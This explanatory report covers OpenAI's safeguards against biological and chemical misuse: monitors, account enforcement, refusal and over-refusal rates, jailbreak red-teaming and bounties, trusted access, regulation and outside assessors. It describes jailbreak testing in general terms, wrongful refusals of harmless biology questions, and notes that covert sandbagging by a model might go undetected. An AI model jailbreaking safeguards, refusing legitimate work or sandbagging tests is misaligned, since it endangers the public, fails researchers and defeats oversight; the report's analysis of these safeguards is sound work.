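The remaining safeguards apply to the user's account. One blocked question would probably have no further consequences, but accounts that reach certain risk thresholds go to a deeper automated review and, "in certain cases", to a human reviewer. OpenAI looks for signs of malicious intent and for patterns, such as repeated attempts to get usable help that its policy forbids. It may then monitor the account more closely, tighten the blocking, suggest that the user apply for trusted access, cut off the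 account's access to advanced biology, or suspend or ban the account. Companies that build products on OpenAI's models can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI's description of this process doesn't include how many accounts it reviews or bans.

This design follows from OpenAI's threat model. The company thinks a novice would need "repeated, tailored troubleshooting across multiple steps", so it worries less about one bad answer than about a user who keeps probing. Account enforcement matters for the same reason. If a filter missed one request in 20, and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A ban limits the number of attempts, though a banned user may be able to open another account.

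Layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different requests. Astra gave an unsafe answer to 3% of the dual-use prompts in one of OpenAI's tests. If a monitor missed 10% of unsafe answers (an invented figure) and its mistakes were independent of the model's, unsafe answers to only 0.3% of the prompts would get through. If the monitor failed on the same prompts as the model, all 3% would get through. OpenAI therefore trains the model's refusals separately from the monitors to "decorrelate" them.

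None of this would stop someone who stole the model and ran it without monitors, so OpenAI's safeguards also include security controls. Examples are limits on who can access the model's parameters and what data can leave the company's systems.

### What the safeguards catch and what they wrongly block

In September 2026, OpenAI published results for how its models respond to biology prompts without the monitors. The prompts came from real use, red teaming and artificial examples that OpenAI had kept out of training.

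| Model | Severe-risk prompts handled safely | Dual-use prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 95.8% | 92.6% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.8% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 99.8% | 98.0% | 3.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 98.5% | 96.2% | 4.2% |

Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, unsafe answers to the most serious prompts fell from 5.7% to 0.2%. Refusals of harmless prompts doubled, from 1.1% to 2.2%, which OpenAI calls a "slight regression". That seems a good trade, and Astra still refuses far fewer harmless prompts than GPT-5.5 did.

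Still, 0.2% is 200 failures in 100,000, and Heidecke of OpenAI said in 2025 that even one would be too many. The comparison is harsh, because some prompts came from people trying to break the model and the figure leaves out the monitors. But the model's training alone does not come close to his standard.

OpenAI tests the monitors on borderline and high-risk conversations from real use, cases its investigators have found, and artificial examples. It described the safety reasoner's performance as comparable to GPT-5.5's.

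SecureBio tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, using BioTIER, a set of requests of which a model should refuse some and answer others. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. An answer without substance counted as a refusal.

SecureBio's 82.9% is much lower than OpenAI's own figures, probably because OpenAI measures whether a model follows OpenAI's policy, while SecureBio decided for itself what a model should refuse. OpenAI's policy may allow some of the 17.1% of requests that Astra answered. SecureBio also notes that the answers a model gives can vary widely in risk. Still, Astra answered about one in six of the requests that outside specialists thought it should refuse, and that disagreement deserves more explanation than OpenAI has given.

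Wrong refusals matter more than their low rate suggests, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 in every million biology questions are dangerous. At the BioTIER rates, the safeguards would block about 83 of them and about 47,000 harmless questions, or roughly 570 harmless questions for every dangerous one. The real ratio may be better, since everyday biology questions are probably easier to recognize as harmless than test questions. But it would still be a mistake to treat a blocked question as evidence of bad intent, and OpenAI is right to look for patterns before it bans anyone.

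### Attempts to break the safeguards

Ordinary test prompts do not measure how well the safeguards withstand someone trying to defeat them. The usual method of attack is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions. OpenAI is most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden questions without changes. These would suit the attackers in its threat model, who need help repeatedly.

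OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks that other AI models had written to defeat its predecessors. Without the monitors, Astra refused to give unsafe help in 97.3% of the high-risk biology attacks and 98.2% of the severe ones. Half the prompts in each set came from an attacking model that had played no part in Astra's training, so familiarity with the attacks can't fully explain the scores. But attacks written specifically against Astra might succeed more often.

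OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks automatically. In one part of this work, the model under attack alone used the equivalent of 200,000 hours, or almost 23 years, on a single A100, a widely used AI chip. Unlike outsiders, the attackers could read Astra's private reasoning and OpenAI's internal safety policies, so they should have found weaknesses more easily.

Four private red-teaming organizations then attacked Astra with its safeguards on. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. A jailbreak counted if it got the model to do things that OpenAI's policies forbid while leaving its abilities largely intact, because some jailbreaks produce useless answers. None of the four found one that counted. This is encouraging, but OpenAI reports a single result for all the testing, and it explains how it measured the loss of ability for cybersecurity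 but not for biology.

SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused the requests in one of its tests when the monitors were off, and OpenAI corrected this before the release. Every version with the full safeguards refused those requests throughout the assessment, so the monitors had compensated for a gap in the model's training. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30, 2026, and received updated versions a week later.

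OpenAI also offers rewards to outsiders for breaking its biological safeguards. It opened the first bounty on July 17, 2025, the day it released ChatGPT agent. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), participants had to find one prompt that would get the model to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. The company invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk.

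OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) announced a second round that September with the same kind of challenge. The attack had to work from a new chat without setting off OpenAI's moderation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), the first person to find such a prompt would get $25,000. The first team to answer all ten questions with several prompts would get $10,000, and OpenAI might pay smaller amounts for partial success.

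OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened for applications in April 2026, had only five questions. OpenAI described them as "bio safety" questions and did not mention chemistry. The top reward was still $25,000. On July 9, OpenAI (2026) doubled it to $50,000 and made the bounty a permanent private program for GPT-5.6 and later models.

OpenAI did not say in July whether anyone had won. Participants sign a nondisclosure agreement, which for the GPT-5.5 round covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could not have announced the win either. The higher reward doesn't show whether anyone won, since OpenAI might have raised it because nobody had succeeded or because it wanted more people to try. There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret, but OpenAI could publish how many people took part and how many succeeded without revealing how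 anyone did it. Outsiders could then judge the bounty's results as well as its design.

### Fuller access for vetted scientists

OpenAI has official ways for the vaccine researcher to get more help without a jailbreak. Its Trusted Access for Biology Research program, for example, gives vetted organizations more permissive versions of its general models for legitimate work. OpenAI still monitors their use and blocks the highest-risk kinds of help.

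OpenAI has also built a separate family of models for biologists, called GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the first version on April 16, initially for qualified business customers in the United States. Applicants had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reported that researchers were warning at the time that models trained on biological data could help people design dangerous pathogens. More than 100 scientists had called for tighter controls on such data.

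OpenAI called the preview a "limited release" on its application form, *Request access*, and told applicants that those it turned down might qualify later. On September 11, it ended the preview and opened GPT-Rosalind to eligible organizations worldwide.

OpenAI now offers two levels of access, according to its November 2026 help page *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. Research is for "frontier biological work" and includes the newest model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research, for a limited number of organizations. Discovery has its own safeguards and stricter monitoring, and organizations must go through another review to move up to Research.

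To get either, the vaccine company would need a business agreement with OpenAI. An employee authorized to represent the company would verify its identity, describe the research and explain how the company would use the model. If OpenAI approved, a verified owner or administrator would accept the terms and activate the service, and the company would then give access to named staff. It could not give outsiders access by building the model into a product.

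On May 29, 2026, OpenAI added a program for people working on defenses against biological threats. In *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, OpenAI offered sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind to developers of tools such as early warning systems, and extended trusted access to selected US government bodies and allied partners. The application page, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, lists disease modeling, monitoring biological threats and developing medical countermeasures among the eligible work. Qualified applicants from any country can apply.

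OpenAI's first partners include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA so that laboratories and suppliers can stop dangerous ones. Another partner, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government research center, is working on medical countermeasures. A third, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, wants to speed up vaccine development.

The argument for this program is that restricting OpenAI's own models cannot be enough. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) noted in June that advanced biological AI is "becoming increasingly available across the scientific ecosystem", so attackers may eventually get similar help elsewhere. Better screening and faster vaccines would protect people whichever model an attacker used. It is too early to know how much GPT-Rosalind will contribute, because the partners in the May announcement mostly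 described things they planned to test or build.

Trusted access also carries a risk because it relies on vetting an institution instead of judging each question, and a respectable institution can employ a dangerous person or lose control of an account. OpenAI lists insiders among the threats it considers, which is a good reason to keep monitoring approved users.

### The cost to legitimate researchers

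The rate of wrongly refused questions understates how much the safeguards hinder scientists, because OpenAI's test counts a refusal as a mistake only if the prompt was harmless. The vaccine researcher's question about a respiratory virus would probably fall under "dual use", where holding back counts as a success. A geneticist who works with fruit flies may hardly notice the safeguards, but the model may withhold help that a virologist needs.

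OpenAI calls account enforcement a "coarse tool" and accepts that its systems may flag valuable defensive work. For example, they might flag a scientist who asks many detailed questions about one dangerous virus, because those questions can resemble attempts to get weapons information.

OpenAI's main answer to both problems is trusted access. This is better than loosening the rules for everyone, because the institution takes on some responsibility and OpenAI can judge a request by more than its wording. OpenAI also tries to reduce wrong refusals in its general models, and offers all users a free add-on that connects those models to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

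But access depends on where a scientist works. The biology programs are for organizations, whereas in cybersecurity individuals can verify their identity and apply. OpenAI has a separate plan with free places for academic laboratories, but only at US universities. Laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement or a project that qualifies for the biodefense program. An independent researcher, or one at a poor university abroad, may therefore face the same restrictions as an anonymous user. OpenAI could show how serious this problem is by publishing how many applications it receives, how many it rejects and how long a decision takes.

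### How OpenAI divides the work

At least five other jobs OpenAI has advertised affect what happens to the vaccine researcher's question. The threat modeler works out whether an attacker would need help fixing a failed virus experiment. If so, someone has to define which questions count as asking for that help.

OpenAI asks in its advertisement for a model policy manager, "Where is the boundary between legitimate scientific inquiry and information that could enable misuse?" The manager writes risk taxonomies, which are structured lists that sort chemical and biological requests by subject and danger. They cover both chemical synthesis and work with pathogens. An entry might distinguish explaining how a virus enters a cell from helping someone grow it.

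OpenAI uses these taxonomies in training data, evaluations and monitoring. This keeps the safeguards consistent but limits the benefit of training them separately. If the manager puts a dangerous procedure in a harmless category, the model may learn to answer questions about it, the monitors may let the answers through, and the tests may count both errors as correct. Outside tests such as SecureBio's are valuable partly because they don't use OpenAI's categories.

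OpenAI wants a biosecurity policy manager who thinks "in terms of actor, environment, and trajectory — not just prompt content". The actor is the person asking, the environment is the institution and the rules it works under, and the trajectory is how the person's behavior changes over time. The same question about a respiratory virus would look different coming from an approved vaccine laboratory than from a new account that had spent a week asking how to obtain the virus.

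This manager helps design the trusted access programs, including how OpenAI vets organizations, how much access it gives each one and when it checks them again. The manager also writes enforcement standards and instructions for the people who review accounts, who may include the CBRN abuse investigator OpenAI was seeking in March.

The biosafety red-teaming specialist tries to break the safeguards that this work produces. According to OpenAI's job description, the specialist designs realistic misuse scenarios, keeps the bounty's questions up to date, helps select its participants, and makes the final assessment of the biological risk before OpenAI pays a reward. That last task explains why OpenAI wants eight years of CBRN experience. A jailbreak may produce convincing laboratory instructions, and only someone with experience can tell whether they would work.

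The mitigation researcher develops new safeguards. The advertisement for this job lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, among the methods to use. The monitors that read a model's activations are one practical use of this research. The job calls for a degree in computer science, machine learning or a related field, two years in AI safety and four in research engineering. OpenAI expects the researcher to get biological knowledge from colleagues. In 2025, OpenAI advertised for a research lead to oversee the whole set of safeguards.

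The March vacancy was for a researcher to measure the danger that these other people try to control. The mitigation researcher belongs to the same team and also builds some evaluations, so the two jobs overlap somewhat. But the March researcher had no duty to write rules, vet scientists, review accounts or block answers. The red-teaming specialist also runs tests, but tests the safeguards and therefore leaves them on, while the March researcher would test what the model knows, which is best done with as few safeguards as possible. The specialist's findings belong in the Safeguards Report, and the March researcher's belong in the Capabilities Report.

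OpenAI already treats its flagship models as High capability, so a slightly better score on a virology exam would not change their safeguards, but the tests for Critical capability could. To prepare for a model that reaches that level, OpenAI is developing four detailed threat scenarios, and it held a two-day workshop with 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders. The workshop helped it choose which obstacles to test for, from creative ideas to laboratory automation, and added to the list of further safeguards it is considering. OpenAI has not published that list, and the results of tests like those in the March vacancy would determine when it needs the additional safeguards.

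## June to December 2026: the vacancy closes, and who checks the work

OpenAI stopped taking applications for the March vacancy in the summer of 2026. By late September its careers page listed no research job with biology or chemistry in the title. Its models still needed testing for biological and chemical risks, and outsiders were asking who besides OpenAI checked the results.

### How the vacancy ended

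On June 7, the job aggregator ScoutJobs showed OpenAI's vacancy as posted 21 hours earlier. OpenAI may have republished the advertisement, or the aggregator may only just have copied it. Axios reported on July 15 that OpenAI was still hiring for the job. By August 24, the job board of Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm, had marked its copy of the advertisement "no longer accepting applications". Two days later, Glynn Capital's copy carried the same notice.

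These dates suggest that the vacancy closed between mid-July and late August, but this is uncertain because the closed Omega copy has a different salary range from the one Axios gave and could be an older listing for the same job. The firmest evidence is from OpenAI's own website, where the vacancy's address led on September 20 to a list of 817 jobs that did not include it.

The closing notices give no reason and name no one. OpenAI may have hired a researcher, assigned the tests to existing staff, or dropped the job. The vacancy closed around the time the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, and only the timing links the report to the closing. The September list included a job called "Data Scientist, Preparedness", so OpenAI was at least still using the name.

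Most of the jobs closest to the March vacancy had also gone. The list had no threat modeler, no CBRN abuse investigator and no biosafety red-teaming specialist, a job OpenAI had been advertising in June. The only title with "bio" in it was for a support engineer in biosciences. But OpenAI was still looking for researchers to work on cybersecurity risks, on the safety of self-improving AI, and on "Safety Training, National Security". It was also still advertising for a "Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations", a general job developing safeguards against extreme risks.

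Titles are a poor guide to what these jobs involve. The list included a "Model Policy Manager", and in the August version of that advertisement OpenAI wanted someone to write its policies on chemical and biological risk. The March title had included that subject, but OpenAI had since removed it. It could just as easily recruit someone to test models' knowledge of biology under a general title, so the September list doesn't show that it had stopped hiring for this work.

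### Binding rules in California and Europe

Critics object that companies do this work out of public view and without binding rules. Axios made a similar point at the end of its July article, writing that "the absence of a coherent regulatory regime" left companies to take the lead on guardrails.

By December 2026, OpenAI had a legal duty in both California and the European Union to assess whether its models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. Neither set of rules specifies a test score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, or requires a regulator's approval before a launch.

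California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. One of those risks is that a model gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and so contributes to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

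That threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which covers harm to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The difference matters most for chemistry, because a chemical attack is more likely than an epidemic to stay within one building or district. A poisoning that killed 100 people would count as catastrophic in California but would fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI concentrates its tests on biology because the potential death toll is greater, but that reason is weaker under a law with a threshold of 50 people.

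The law also affects the documents the March researcher would have helped to write. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size, though a public case could do it more harm by damaging its reputation.

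SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage these risks, a group that would probably include the March researcher. A developer may not punish them for warning the authorities if they have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also give them a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. The law would help a researcher who cannot delay a launch and whose results the company's leaders ignore, but it would not help with an ordinary disagreement about where to set a threshold.

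The EU's rules on outside testing are stricter. Under its AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. OpenAI has signed a code of practice that explains how companies can comply. Signatories must always assess four kinds of risk: CBRN, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. In Europe, OpenAI must therefore assess chemical risks, as well as the nuclear and radiological risks it keeps on a secondary list. The code leaves open whether biological tests are an adequate substitute for chemical ones.

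Signatories must also have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model for these risks. The code makes exceptions if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none. Outside testing is optional under the Preparedness Framework.

Companies send their detailed safety reports to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. This partly addresses the complaint about secrecy, because some officials outside the company can examine the evidence. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could enforce these duties from August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

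In both places, OpenAI still does most of the technical work. It chooses the questions, decides which scores are worrying and argues that its safeguards are good enough. The laws make it harder for the company to abandon its published rules quietly, but they don't specify how to measure a model's knowledge of pathogens or poisons.

### Bills and promises in Washington

The United States had no comparable federal law in December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by December 4: the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's would remain in force.

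Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would probably change OpenAI's biological work the most, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The government could stop a release even if OpenAI's leaders wanted to go ahead.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The liability rule seems to suit an AI agent breaking into a company's servers better than a person following a model's advice to make a poison, since in the second case the person does the harm.

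The White House has relied on voluntary promises. In September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that includes independent audits and internal controls. Duball wrote in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would "stick to a self-regulatory framework".

In early December the companies added dates to their pledges (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges have no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.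 The published list of deadlines also doesn't mention biology or chemistry, so an auditor could meet the commitment without looking at any virology tests.

Moving the tests from companies to the government would not by itself make them public. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The federal center for AI safety is an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff were informally reporting to a White House office in November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This raised concerns about the center's independence.

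OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for more public oversight, with common rules on transparency and stronger public institutions that could test models before release and support independent assessments. Its detailed proposals are about cybersecurity.

### The embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations whose staff would examine its safety work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot in which the assessors work in a secure environment on the company's premises. Depending on the assessment, they can see unreleased versions of models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible.

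| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and later its monitoring |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behavior such as deception and manipulation |

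OpenAI says the initial assessments focus on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. This first phase does not cover biological and chemical misuse. The main fear in biology is that someone outside the company will get dangerous help from a released model.

Two months earlier, in September, OpenAI had described a broader program with four areas for outside assessment, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One area was its safeguards, including whether they withstand jailbreaks and prevent uplift in biology and cybersecurity. Assessors would have "grey box" access, which usually means that they know only some of how a system works. OpenAI therefore accepts that embedded or other outside assessors should examine its biological safeguards, but none of the first four agreements gives anyone that task.

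Two of the assessments could still affect how far OpenAI's biology scores can be trusted. Apollo will check whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind a model's attempt to subvert its developers. OpenAI has admitted it would probably miss covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra. If Apollo finds that such reasoning is easy to detect, the low scores on tests for Critical capability will be more reassuring.

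Transluce's project is closer to what the March researcher would do, but in another field. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Reviewers doing the same for the biology tests could go through the failed questions on TroubleshootingBench, check the answer keys and judge whether the thresholds make sense, which outsiders who see only the scores can't do.

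The terms limit what the public will learn. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

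Many safety researchers thought this fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sam Altman had said outside evaluators would get "employee level" access. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this, but he agreed that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. He also thought Goodfire's part looked "a lot like" contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff.

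These criticisms seem fair, but the restrictions would be easier to defend in biology than in alignment, because a full account of how a model helped with a dangerous virus could be dangerous. But an assessor could keep the details secret and publish the number of failures, the severity of the worst one and whether OpenAI fixed it.

### Who already checks the biology

OpenAI has used outside testers for biological risk under separate arrangements. It says it has supported independent evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and that for GPT-5 these covered whether the model could produce workable plans for laboratory experiments. SecureBio has since assessed several models before release. It follows published principles that build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and says these principles are meant to keep its assessments transparent and independent.

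OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that government institutes had also tested o3, with the US institute testing it on biology and the UK institute on chemical risk. OpenAI's own published tests leave out chemistry.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has also been trying to get past OpenAI's biological safeguards since May 2025, including those of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5. OpenAI describes this as a continuing collaboration, not tied to any one launch, and says it gave the institute in-depth access and did custom work to support deeper testing. This arrangement is probably closer to an embedded assessment of biological safeguards than anything in the November agreements. But the institute looks for biological misuse "as defined by OpenAI's policies", so it may miss dangers those policies overlook.
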